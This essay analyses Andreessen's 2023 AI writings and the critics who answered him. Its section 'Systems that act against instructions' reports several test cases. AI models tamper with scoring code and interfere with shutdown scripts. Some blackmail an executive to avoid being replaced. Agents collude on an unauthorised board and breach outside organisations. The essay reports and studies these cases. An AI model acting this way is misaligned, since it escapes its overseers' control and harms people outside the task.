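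Andreessen's question "Whose human values?" still stands. Better alignment techniques give any owner of a model more control over what it says. In the *Post*'s test, Grok leaned left on many subjects, but on transgender rights it gave only the right-wing side, which is also Musk's position. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone at the company intervened. Researchers who want to prevent a catastrophe are therefore also developing tools that a partisan owner can use, and solving the technical problem would not settle who should control them.

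Governments can still separate the two subjects. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It continued to test whether models could help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks.

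## The October 2023 manifesto: its sources and its enemies

In June 2023 Andreessen answered fears of extinction and fears of censorship separately. Four months later, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) listed both as enemies, along with environmental goals and several kinds of business ethics. Andreessen had stopped arguing about particular rules. He described a world in which technology and markets produce nearly everything good, and people who want to slow them down are misled by bad ideas.

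### A creed in fifteen parts

Andreessen posted the manifesto on 16 October. It has about 5,200 words in 15 parts, with line breaks like a poem's. The political scientist Henry Farrell noted in *The Economist* that the words "We believe" appear 113 times. The phrase is familiar from Christian creeds, and Andreessen uses other religious language, bringing "the good news" near the start and ending with a list of "patron saints". Creeds don't require proof of each line, and Andreessen offers the saints "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations" and tells readers to read them.

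Andreessen argues that societies must grow or die, and that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He says rich countries are losing population and the use of resources has limits, so only technology can keep growth going forever. Most economists would accept much of this, since the rise in living standards over the past 250 years came largely from new ways to make things.

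Andreessen is careless about population, though. He writes that the world's population may already be shrinking, but it had passed eight billion less than a year earlier and was still growing by tens of millions a year. He also expects abundance to bring "a lot more people", perhaps 50 billion, although he says himself that the richest societies are losing population.

Andreessen's best-supported claim about markets draws on the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create. Most of the rest goes to customers through lower prices. Andreessen concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". But the estimate is an average for the American economy over half a century, so it doesn't describe every invention, and it leaves out harm to people who neither bought nor sold the product. Nordhaus won his Nobel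 prize for work on one such harm, climate change, and he favours a carbon tax.

Andreessen also makes an argument about jobs that he had not used in June. He says that in a free market, David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because she cannot bill a client for the hours she spends typing. Likewise, AI systems might leave some work to people even if they could do all of it better, as long as computing power was scarce and had more valuable uses. But the principle puts no lower limit on wages. If an AI secretary costs a dollar an hour to run, nobody will pay a human one much more for the same work.

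### "A form of murder"

Andreessen describes AI as "a universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. Axios wrote that his argument would have been powerful if he had stopped there. But he also writes that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that deaths a blocked AI system would have prevented are "a form of murder".

There is a serious idea in this. A regulator who blocks a bad medicine gets the credit, while nobody can name the patients who died because a good one came late. Those deaths count as much as any others. But murder requires intent, and someone who delays a technology because he thinks it might kill people does not intend anyone's death. If we ignore intent and count only deaths, we have to count them on both sides. A delay then saves lives on balance if:

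(fall in the chance of catastrophe) × (deaths in the catastrophe) > (lives AI would save each year) × (years of delay)

Suppose AI would save a million lives a year and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. A year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 8,000. Even if AI could prevent every death, about 60 million a year, the threshold would be only about 1 in 130. A delay that doesn't lower the danger has no benefit, and Andreessen thinks there is no danger to lower. His conclusion therefore rests on that belief, as it did in June, and calling delay "murder" adds no further argument.

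### Twelve names for one enemy

Andreessen says his enemies are "not bad people" but bad ideas. He believes that for six decades someone has waged a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life, and he gives twelve names under which it has operated:

- On AI and online platforms: "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics".
- On the environment and growth: "sustainability", "Sustainable Development Goals", "de-growth" and "the limits of growth".
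- On how companies behave: "social responsibility", "risk management", "ESG" (judging companies on their environmental, social and governance records) and "stakeholder capitalism" (the view that companies should serve workers and communities as well as shareholders).
- On uncertain dangers in general: "Precautionary Principle".

Andreessen lists all twelve enemies in one sentence and traces many of the ideas behind them to Communism. They have much less in common than this suggests. Supporters of de-growth want rich countries to produce less, but the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals include economic growth and an end to poverty, which Andreessen also wants. Some researchers in tech ethics have accused those who worry about existential risk of distracting the public from harm that AI already does. Banks and insurers practise risk management every day, and a16z presumably does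 too. On the firm's website, the manifesto carries a legal notice that any investment in an a16z fund "involves a high degree of risk" and that posts do not represent the firm's views.

Andreessen puts all twelve ideas under one heading, which lets him reject them without answering any. In June he gave the fear of extinction its own section, where a reader could examine his comparison of AI to a toaster and disagree with it. In October he lists "existential risk" alongside ESG as a name for the enemy, without argument, which gives a reader who hates ESG some reason to hate AI safety too.

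The list also brings together people who may never have thought about AI. An oil executive annoyed by ESG, a conservative angry about content moderation and a founder afraid of licensing can each find an opponent on it, and Andreessen tells them they share an enemy. By then, ESG was a target on the right, and Texas and Florida had passed laws against it.

Andreessen does not keep to his promise to attack only ideas. He writes that "our elites" have a "nihilistic wish" for "more suffering and death", and he calls credentialed experts "delusional, unelected, and unaccountable".

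Further down, Andreessen names more enemies, including stagnation, central planning, bureaucracy and speech control. One line, "corruption, regulatory capture, monopolies, cartels", is nearly all that remains of the economic argument he made in June. The line arguably commits him to opposing monopolies even where he might profit from them, but he also claims that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels", which leaves the government as their only cause. His own career contradicts this. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in operating systems, partly by obstructing the browser made by Netscape, the company Andreessen co-founded. No regulator had given Microsoft that monopoly, and the government sued to stop the abuse.

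### Hayek, Marinetti and Nietzsche

The 56 patron saints include many free-market economists, the mathematician Ada Lovelace, Andy Warhol, three accounts on X and John Galt, the hero of Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. Some of them fit badly. Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto with Albert Einstein in 1955 warning that hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race, a danger now called existential risk. Andreessen also claims to hold what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the "Constrained Vision", the view that people are permanently flawed. Sowell thought that people who hold this view expect trade-offs and distrust anyone who promises solutions, but Andreessen writes that there is no material problem that more technology cannot solve.

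Andreessen takes his case against central control from Friedrich Hayek. In 1945 Hayek asked how an economy uses knowledge that no single person has, and gave the example of tin. If a mine closes, the price of tin rises, and people around the world use less of it without needing to know why. A planning office would first have to gather everything those people know about their own needs and substitutes, and it could never keep up. Andreessen's version is that "all actual information is on the edges" and the centre "knows nothing".

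This is a strong argument against planning an economy and a much weaker one against safety rules. Prices convey information about things that people buy and sell, and nobody buys or sells the risk of an AI catastrophe. A company that causes one can lose no more than it is worth, so it has too little reason to pay for preventing it. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek accepted that a government may ban poisonous substances or require precautions in their use, and recognised that prices do not account for factory smoke. Moreover, the people at "the edges" with the most direct information about AI include the scientists and executives who had signed the extinction statement that spring.

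The most surprising source is the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti. Andreessen paraphrases what he calls "a manifesto of a different time and place" and does not name it there, though Marinetti is among the saints. The source is Marinetti's *The Futurist Manifesto*, from 1909. Andreessen's wording follows one English translation and changes a single word. Another translation, *The Founding and Manifesto of Futurism*, has the same ideas in quite different words:

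| Andreessen, 2023 | Marinetti, 1909 | Another translation of Marinetti |
|---|---|---|
| "Beauty exists only in struggle." | "Beauty exists only in struggle." | "Except in struggle, there is no more beauty." |
| "There is no masterpiece that has not an aggressive character." | "There is no masterpiece that has not an aggressive character." | "No work without an aggressive character can be a masterpiece." |
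| "Technology must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown" | "Poetry must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown" | "Poetry must be conceived as a violent attack on unknown forces" |
| "to force them to bow before man" | "to force them to bow before man" | "to reduce and prostrate them before man" |

Two articles later, Marinetti glorifies war as "the only cure for the world", praises contempt for women, and then promises to demolish museums and libraries. In 1919 he helped write the Fascist Manifesto. Andreessen repeats none of this, and it would be unfair to call him a fascist for quoting Marinetti. He writes that technology doesn't care about anyone's race, religion or sex, and that the best moral defence of markets is that they divert people who would otherwise raise armies into peaceful work.

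Marinetti still contributes a taste for aggression and risk. Andreessen puts "aggression" among the technological values and praises "leaps into the unknown". He also replaced "poetry" with "technology" in Marinetti's line about assaulting the unknown, which makes a large difference because a reactor or an AI system, unlike a poem, can hurt people who never agreed to the risk. Marinetti was 32 and attacking the establishment when he wrote his manifesto, and he invited younger writers to throw the Futurists into the waste basket when they reached forty. Andreessen was 52 and sat on the board of Meta.

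Andreessen takes the Last Man from Friedrich Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*. The Last Man has given up ambition for comfort. He works only as a pastime, avoids both wealth and poverty because they are too much trouble, and announces that he has discovered happiness. Andreessen quotes the passage at length and comments, "Our enemy is… that." This treats a preference for safety as a fault of character. He also borrows Nietzsche's term "ressentiment", a bitterness that people turn into moral values, and says that his opponents suffer from it and need help, a diagnosis that doesn't require him to answer their arguments.

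The Last Man is also a problem for Andreessen's own programme. He wants all physical goods to become as cheap as pencils, but the Last Man would be most at home in a world where nobody lacks anything. Andreessen seems to notice the difficulty, since he rejects a universal basic income because it would turn people into "zoo animals". He does not explain why living off the output of machines would be better for them than living off state payments.

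### Nick Land and effective accelerationism

Andreessen credits the phrase "techno-capital machine" to Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. The phrase describes an accelerating loop in which profits pay for new technology, which creates more profits. Land regarded capitalism as an autonomous force that was remaking society, and he expected artificial intelligence to surpass humans. He later became known for his attacks on democracy.

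Andreessen keeps the loop but reverses Land's conclusion. He says the machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is" and that "all the machines work for us". He gives no reason, though the argument about AI risk depends on this point. Land's future resembles the one that safety researchers fear, in which a process that nobody chose and nobody can stop makes people irrelevant. The main difference is that Land did not want anyone to try to stop it.

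Land's ideas reached Silicon Valley partly through effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in May 2022 with a newsletter by four pseudonymous authors. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many effective altruists give priority to AI risk. Followers of e/acc want to accelerate technology, above all AI, and call their opponents "doomers" or "decels".

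The founders justify this with an unusual reading of physics. They say that the universe tends towards greater entropy, roughly disorder, and that life speeds this up by consuming energy. In their view, a civilisation therefore serves the universe's purpose by using more and more energy and spreading into space. They measure progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they command. They see capital markets and technology as the means of progress and advanced AI as the next step. Many of them think competition between AI systems would keep people safer than a regulator could. But the tendency of entropy to increase is a physical fact, and it gives nobody a duty to speed it up.

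Two of the four founding accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, come first in Andreessen's list of saints because the list is alphabetical and puts symbols before letters. In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that @BasedBeffJezos belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Most readers could not have known who he was when Andreessen recommended him.

Andreessen had put "e/acc" in his social media profile by the summer, and much of the manifesto matches the movement's views. He says he believes in "accelerationism", names deceleration as an enemy, wants vastly more energy and expects people to settle other planets. But he never uses the name "e/acc" or mentions entropy in the text. He also leaves out the idea, which Verdon has entertained, that AI may replace humans as the dominant species, and insists that people will always be "the masters of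 technology".

This is hard to reconcile with Land's loop. If the machine runs by itself, it doesn't need help, and regulators pose little threat to it. Andreessen says it "never ends", yet he also wants "conscious and deliberate propulsion" to keep it going. His main example, nuclear power, is a technology that stalled.

### Nuclear power and the precautionary principle

Andreessen calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral" and says it would have prevented almost all progress since people first used fire. He claims its inventors wanted to stop the spread of civilian nuclear power, and he calls that effort "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He writes that President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and that the country never built them because bad ideas "effectively outlawed fission".

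The example of nuclear power supports Andreessen's argument in one respect. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution, even counting the Chernobyl accident. Where fear of reactors kept coal plants open, caution led to more deaths. Opponents of reactors focused on the danger of nuclear power and largely overlooked the danger of coal.

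His history is less reliable. Scholars usually trace the precautionary principle to West German policy on air pollution in the early 1970s. American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors from the mid-1970s onwards, partly because demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil crisis and high interest rates made plants that took a decade to build very expensive. Regulation was also partly to blame, because stricter rules added to the cost, particularly after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. But the United States did not outlaw fission, and in October 2023 it had more than 90 working reactors, the most of any country. One in Georgia had begun commercial operation that July, years late and far over budget.

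France came closest to building the nuclear power Andreessen wanted. From 1974 its government had a state-owned company build dozens of reactors, which now supply about two thirds of the country's electricity. That was central planning, which the manifesto also lists as an enemy. France added the precautionary principle to its constitution in 2005 and has kept running its reactors. Even in the United States, the nuclear industry has depended since 1957 on a law that limits what its companies must pay after an accident.

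France can do both because the principle comes in stronger and weaker forms. A strong form bars anyone from introducing a technology before proving it safe, which might well have prevented the use of fire. The 1992 Rio Declaration says governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse to delay cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. This weaker form would not have prevented the use of fire, but Andreessen doesn't distinguish between the two.

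One of the manifesto's own goals shows why some things should be checked in advance. Andreessen wants to raise everyone's energy consumption to the level of the rich world and then multiply it by 1,000. If he means the American level, about 9 kilowatts per person, eight billion people would use about 72,000 terawatts, or some two fifths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, so even if nuclear plants supplied this much without carbon emissions, the planet would warm by tens of degrees. Nobody is about to build such a system, but a short calculation is a better way to learn about the problem than trial and error.

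Nuclear power is therefore weak evidence about AI. It shows that people can exaggerate a danger and suffer serious harm as a result. But nearly everyone was still alive to learn from even the worst reactor accident, whereas the people who signed the extinction statement fear an accident that would leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Anyone who thinks the signatories are wrong has to explain why.

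### What Andreessen dropped after June

The words "China", "open source" and "startup" do not appear in the manifesto, and Andreessen mentions neither Congress nor AI licences. His June essay ended with a five-part plan, but the manifesto has none. He also drops his earlier concessions that criminals and terrorists would use AI and that many technologies had led to bad outcomes. He still acknowledges that technology can create problems, but only to add that more technology will solve them.

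Andreessen's targets also changed. In June he argued that chief executives who wanted a cartel would profit from AI rules. The October manifesto accuses no AI company and instead attacks professors, bureaucrats and institutions "trying to justify their ongoing funding", which echoes his earlier charge that researchers make their living from panic. OpenAI's managers could have enjoyed most of the manifesto, but probably not the June essay.

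In June, Andreessen had demanded a testable hypothesis from others, but his manifesto's claim that technology can solve every material problem is not testable. Whenever a problem remains, he can reply that the solution has not arrived yet.

Andreessen describes techno-optimism as "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", and says its followers may be on the left or the right. Fortune (2023) called the manifesto "a political-economic tract" and a defence of libertarian capitalism. That description is mostly fair, though few strict libertarians would say, as Andreessen does, that profits are aligned with a welfare system that protects the vulnerable. In October 2023, he and his partner Ben Horowitz answered listeners' questions about the manifesto in the episode *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), which a16z reissued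 on 1 January 2026.

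## How AI safety researchers replied

Most of the replies from people who worry about AI risk address Andreessen's June essay, because his October manifesto contains no argument about that risk for them to answer. In the June essay he attacked their reasoning and their motives, and they tried to defend both.

### Dwarkesh Patel and Zvi Mowshowitz

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on technology and history, interviewed Andreessen in February 2023. In June he published *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*, which disputes passages from Andreessen's June essay. Some later accounts mistakenly treat it as an answer to the October manifesto.

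Patel agreed with much of that essay. Like Andreessen, he was impatient with the alarm over misinformation and feared that governments would regulate AI badly. But he thought Andreessen offered aphorisms instead of arguments about the danger itself. He also objected, as Jacobs did, that Andreessen treated as one group people who want chatbots to avoid offensive speech and people who fear losing control of AI.

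Andreessen had asked whether a machine would decide to kill people. Patel pointed out that a technology can kill people without anybody wanting it to. The scientists who built the Chernobyl reactor did not want a meltdown, he wrote, and the biologists in Wuhan did not want to release a deadly virus. Nobody has established that the virus came from a laboratory, but the Chernobyl example is enough for the argument.

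Patel also answered Andreessen's warning about China. He wrote that much of the harm from China developing AI first would come from its giving no thought to alignment. If so, the United States would gain little by winning the race through the same neglect. The premise is open to doubt, because a government that wants its chatbots to obey the Communist Party has a strong reason to study how to control them. But Andreessen had also weakened his own case by telling Thompson on Stratechery that he assumed Chinese spies were getting "nightly updates" from the American laboratories, and concluding that China would have the technology whatever happened. On that assumption, American companies can't get far ahead by speeding up, because China would have each advance within a day.

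Andreessen blocked Patel, one of the essay's more sympathetic critics, on Twitter and does not seem to have published an answer to him. Andreessen told Thompson, whom he had also blocked, that he will block someone over a single tweet because he follows 22,000 accounts and has to thin them out, and that he unblocks anyone who asks. The block is therefore not much evidence that he had no answer to Patel.

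Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was puzzled that Andreessen, whom he considered very intelligent and well-meaning, had argued so weakly. He suspected that Andreessen thought public debate could no longer handle nuance. In this view, society can support or oppose progress only as a whole, so anyone who asks for caution about AI also holds back housing, medicine and nuclear power. A defender of progress therefore has to resist every such request, and the quality of each argument hardly matters.

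Mowshowitz wrote this four months before Andreessen put existential risk, ESG and de-growth under one heading, so it was a good prediction. He was hard to dismiss as an enemy of progress, since he wants fewer restrictions on nearly everything except AI. But his theory explains why Andreessen argued as he did. Safety researchers had complained when Andreessen explained their views the same way.

### Goals without life

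Thompson suggested to Andreessen that chimpanzees might once have told one another not to worry about humans. Andreessen repeated his essay's contrast between evolved animals and built machines, and said of AI that "it has what we design into it".

Safety researchers dispute this because developers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They train it to earn high scores, which is closer to breeding dogs than to designing a toaster. A breeder who selects for flat faces may unintentionally produce dogs that can't breathe properly. Similarly, if a system can earn a high score through a shortcut its developers did not foresee, training will reinforce the shortcut.

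In this argument, a system has a goal if it keeps adjusting its actions until it reaches a particular result. It doesn't need feelings or an evolved instinct for survival. Switching a system off will usually stop it from reaching its goal, and that alone could lead a capable system to avoid being switched off. Whether real systems would reason this way was an open question in 2023.

Investors in AI also disagreed with each other on this point. Point Nine, another venture capital firm investing in AI startups, published a rejoinder, *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, about a week after Andreessen's essay. The firm agreed "100%" with his list of benefits but rejected his inference that AI has no goals because it isn't alive.

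Thompson then raised the paperclip problem, a thought experiment in which a very intelligent AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* Andreessen calls the doomers' "catechism", used it to illustrate the orthogonality thesis, which is that we can infer little about a system's goals from its intelligence. Andreessen considers the thesis a sleight of hand. He says one has to believe the machine is clever enough to evade every control and also "so stupid that all it wants to do is make paperclips".

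The paperclip machine would not be stupid, because it would be very good at finding the means to its end. We think that end is worthless because ours are different. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and biologists who understand this still use contraception, yet we don't consider them stupid. A machine could likewise understand what its makers had wanted without acting on it. Thompson also noticed that Andreessen was relying on a similar separation, since he expected a machine far more intelligent than people but with no will of its own. Andreessen did not really answer this, and compared the thesis to the Marxist idea of false consciousness.

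His argument about morality was stronger. He said that doomers claim a powerful AI would be incapable of moral reasoning, and that anyone can disprove this by discussing ethics with a chatbot. He was right that language models discuss ethics well. Much of the older writing about AI risk concerned a literal-minded machine that would misunderstand an instruction, and the chatbots of 2023 already understood most instructions about as well as a person does. But a model that understands ethics may not act on it, just as a person can teach ethics and still cheat on his taxes. Tests of how models act on that understanding came two years later.

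### Can anyone see inside the machine?

Andreessen told Thompson that AI is something "you're completely capable of understanding", because it is mathematics and code that any good textbook explains. Textbooks do explain the calculations, but researchers call these systems black boxes because the calculations don't explain a model's choices. GPT-3 used 175 billion numbers set during training. A person could check any of its multiplications and still not know why it chose one word over another, just as knowing how neurons fire does not explain why somebody voted Republican.

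a16z went further than Andreessen had. In the letter that the firm and others sent to President Biden in November 2023, they wrote that recent advances had "resolved this issue", which ensured the integrity of open-source models. The firm made nearly the same claim in written evidence to a committee of the House of Lords that was studying language models. The claim mattered because the black box is one of the main reasons for testing models before release, and above all before an open release that nobody can reverse. If experts could simply look inside a model and find the danger, there would be less need for rules.

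The advances were real but much smaller than a16z had claimed. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research into how models work internally, was among those who publicly rejected the claim. In October 2023 Anthropic's researchers had broken the activity of a toy model with a single layer and 512 neurons into more than 4,000 patterns, many of which matched something recognisable, such as legal language or DNA sequences. Anthropic repeated the work on one of its commercial models in May 2024 and found millions of patterns, but said that finding them all by the same method would take more computing power than training the model had. By March 2025 its researchers could trace some of the steps a model took to reach an answer, which gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

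Anyone who had solved the problem would be famous, and a16z did not say who had. This weakens the objection that these researchers have no reason to declare it solved because they earn their living from it. The firm also had a better argument for keeping some models open. Outsiders can study a model only if they have access to it, and much of the research on what happens inside language models uses open ones. a16z could have made this argument without claiming that the problem was solved.

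The Lords committee paid more attention to the investors' other warning, about regulatory capture. In its February 2024 report, it recommended that the government protect itself against capture by the big AI companies.

### Systems that act against instructions

In 2023 Andreessen could reasonably ask for evidence. "Are they seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth?" he asked Thompson, who mentioned his strange conversations with Sydney, the name Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes gave itself. Andreessen found this funny. He also imagined a hostile baby AI in a Californian laboratory, unable to take over the world because Nvidia has run out of chips.

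Researchers had better evidence by 2025, most of it from tests. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes cheated on programming tasks. When asked for a faster program, the model might tamper with the code that measured speed. When METR asked it afterwards whether the user had wanted this, it answered no all ten times. Palisade Research, another non-profit, told models that a script was about to shut down their computer. When Palisade gave no instruction about the shutdown, o3 interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7.

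Anthropic's test that June bears most directly on Andreessen's point about moral reasoning. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. Each model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Several models blackmailed him in about 80% or more of runs, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 did so in 96%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. Instructing the models not to blackmail him made it less frequent but did not eliminate it.

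These tests have a weakness that Andreessen might well have raised. The researchers invented the affair and ruled out most other options, so a model may have been completing the kind of story in which such a detail always matters. In July 2025 a group at Britain's AI Security Institute compared the whole field to the 1970s experiments in which psychologists thought they had taught language to apes. They argued that both relied too much on striking anecdotes and too little on control conditions, and that the researchers were too quick to describe what they saw in human terms.

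On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, disclosed a break-in to its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The agents had been taking a test of their hacking skills and were supposed to be cut off from one another. METR investigated and in August published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, which found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought their main purpose was to learn how the test's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers.

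This is close to what the safety researchers had described in 2023. Training had rewarded high scores, and the agents sought information about the score by means their developers had neither chosen nor foreseen. They didn't need to be alive to do this. An investor could reply that OpenAI had told its agents to hack and should not be surprised that they did. That explains their skill at hacking, but OpenAI had not sent them to Hugging Face. The reply also offers limited comfort, because companies increasingly want agents to work for hours with real access to other people's computers.

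Andreessen had told Thompson he would change his mind if an AI started "to do incredibly devious things that it has decided to do". Whether the incident passes that test depends on the meaning of "decided". It falls well short of his examples, the chip factories and the hired hitman. The incident is evidence against the general claim that software only has the goals its makers put there, but it is not evidence that the agents wanted power or wished anyone harm.

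The incident is also a problem for the method Andreessen prefers. "We build the thing, and we test the thing," he said, and then engineers work out the risks and the containment. That has served people well with most technologies. But here the harm happened during the test, and the victim announced the break-in before OpenAI knew who was responsible. An optimist could answer that the damage was limited and that OpenAI learned from the mistake and strengthened its controls. But the next mistake may be harder to recover from when the agents are more capable.

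At the end of July, Anthropic admitted that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Weeks earlier, Andreessen had appeared again on his firm's podcast. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Technology and the Future of Humanity* summarises his belief that technological progress remains "one of humanity's most powerful tools for solving problems". Most safety researchers share that belief, and the breaches do not refute it.

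The response to the break-in gives some support to Andreessen's faith in existing law. Mowshowitz lists the reactions in an autumn 2026 post on his newsletter, thezvi. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, California's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. Even Neil Chilson, a self-described tech optimist, welcomed the federal investigation and hoped that requirements of this kind could prevent harm as well as punish it. Mowshowitz thinks Chilson is too optimistic. All of these actions came after the break-in, and acting only afterward is tolerable when the victim is a company that can restore its servers.

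A Senate subcommittee also held a hearing on "rogue AI", with the heads of METR and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, among the witnesses. Mowshowitz's account of it may be rosy, because it relies on an observer who shares many of his concerns. The observer reported that one senator asked whether Congress should outlaw recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. In a statement for the hearing, the researcher Alex Turner asked for whistleblower protection, quick incident reports, containment from the start of training, and real liability for developers. None of these measures would require a licence, and liability in particular needs no agency to decide who may enter the market. A would-be cartel would therefore be unlikely to want it, though a startup might struggle to pay for the insurance.

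### The quarrel of autumn 2023

People took Andreessen's charge about motives most seriously when scientists made it too. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's main AI research group, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. He thought this fear was a bad idea that had now been combined with another, licensing. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture. He told researchers who supported them, including Hinton and Bengio, that their support gave ammunition to lobbyists who wanted to ban open research. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work that modern AI is built on, so expertise could not settle their disagreement.

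Hinton answered on X that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, and that this did not fit Ng's conspiracy theory. Ng replied that he had not alleged a conspiracy and did not doubt Hinton's sincerity. He disagreed about the risk, and thought the warnings discouraged students from entering the field and encouraged licensing rules that would crush open source.

Hinton won the argument about motives, but he did not refute Ng's point about effects. In Andreessen's terms, Hinton had shown that he was a Baptist, someone who sincerely believes in the danger, but a Baptist's warning can still help a Bootlegger, someone who profits from the regulation. Answering Ng requires showing either that the danger is real enough to justify rules that benefit Bootleggers, or that the rules can avoid benefiting them.

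Bengio and Hinton were among two dozen scientists who published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* in October 2023. The paper asked companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. It also asked governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable future models, so LeCun was right that Bengio and Hinton supported the kind of rule he feared. But the spending proposal would be expensive for established companies. Elsewhere that autumn, Bengio proposed a network of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories to work on defences against dangerous AI, partly because he was afraid of leaving so much power to a few companies. A cartel would have no reason to ask for either measure. Hinton has been much less sympathetic to open models, and has compared releasing the largest ones to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop.

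The accusers also had interests at stake. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away its Llama models, and a licensing rule for open releases would have hurt Meta more than OpenAI. Ng ran a fund that starts AI companies. Both may well have been as sincere as Hinton, and if we judge their arguments on the merits despite their interests, we should do the same for Hinton's and Bengio's.

### Who has something to gain by warning

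Fear of AI predates the AI industry, so AI companies did not invent it. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

Andreessen gave Thompson a different history. He said the movement began hopefully, with a science fiction author's idea of the "singularity", the point at which computers outsmart people and the future becomes unpredictable, and that Bostrom and others later turned it into a prophecy of doom. But the author, Vernor Vinge, had already named human extinction as one possible outcome in his well-known 1993 essay on the subject. The fear also helped create the industry, which is closer to the reverse of Andreessen's account. OpenAI's founders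 started it in 2015 partly because they were worried about powerful AI, and a group of its employees left to found Anthropic because they were more worried. This history is awkward for both sides, because it suggests that the worry was sincere but also that it produced two of the most valuable companies in the field.

Many of the people worried about AI have no stake in those companies. In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked about 2,800 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5%, and more than a third put it at 10% or higher. Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond. Even so, it is very unlikely that all of them were hoping to benefit from AI licensing.

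Some people gave up a good deal to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a witness at the 2026 Senate hearing, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI backed down after *Vox* reported on such agreements. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Then Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

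Someone who gives up a fortune by resigning is much less likely than a chief executive to give a warning he doesn't believe, so his warning is stronger evidence of what he believes. But people also give up fortunes for false beliefs. Resignations are also a biased sample, because worried researchers leave and make the news, while nobody reports on the colleagues who think the risk is small and keep working.

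Researchers don't always lose money by leaving OpenAI, either. Sutskever, who had led its work on controlling superintelligent systems, left and founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion in September 2024 from investors including a16z. Bengio started a safety non-profit, LawZero, in 2025, and Andreessen could say that its staff are paid to be doomers.

In the same post, Mowshowitz makes a newer argument based on interviews released by Palisade, in which current and former employees of AI companies gave their personal views on the risk of extinction. Most were former employees, he writes, because the companies discourage current ones from talking about it, mainly through cultural pressure and sometimes by refusing permission, especially at Anthropic. He considers this a key fact against anyone who calls the warnings marketing or regulatory capture, because a company that wanted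 to spread fear for profit would not be "censoring their own employees on the same topics".

The engineers' silence is a good argument against the cruder charge that fear of extinction is simply an advertisement for a powerful product. It is a weaker argument against the capture theory, because a company that wanted a licensing law might still prefer the warnings to come from its chief executive, who can talk about future models and propose a remedy, rather than from an engineer who thinks the company should stop. Most large employers also restrict what staff may say about sensitive subjects, so the engineers would be silent whether or not the executives were Bootleggers. A company's private requests to legislators are a better guide to what it wants than its executives' speeches or its engineers' silence.

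## Critics who sided with neither camp

Most critics of the October manifesto came from outside AI safety. They were technology writers, social scientists, scholars of AI ethics, conservatives and rival investors. Few of them accepted the whole argument that AI could cause human extinction, though some accepted part of it. Gary Marcus had signed the March letter that asked for a pause, and Vitalik Buterin thinks the danger is worth taking seriously.

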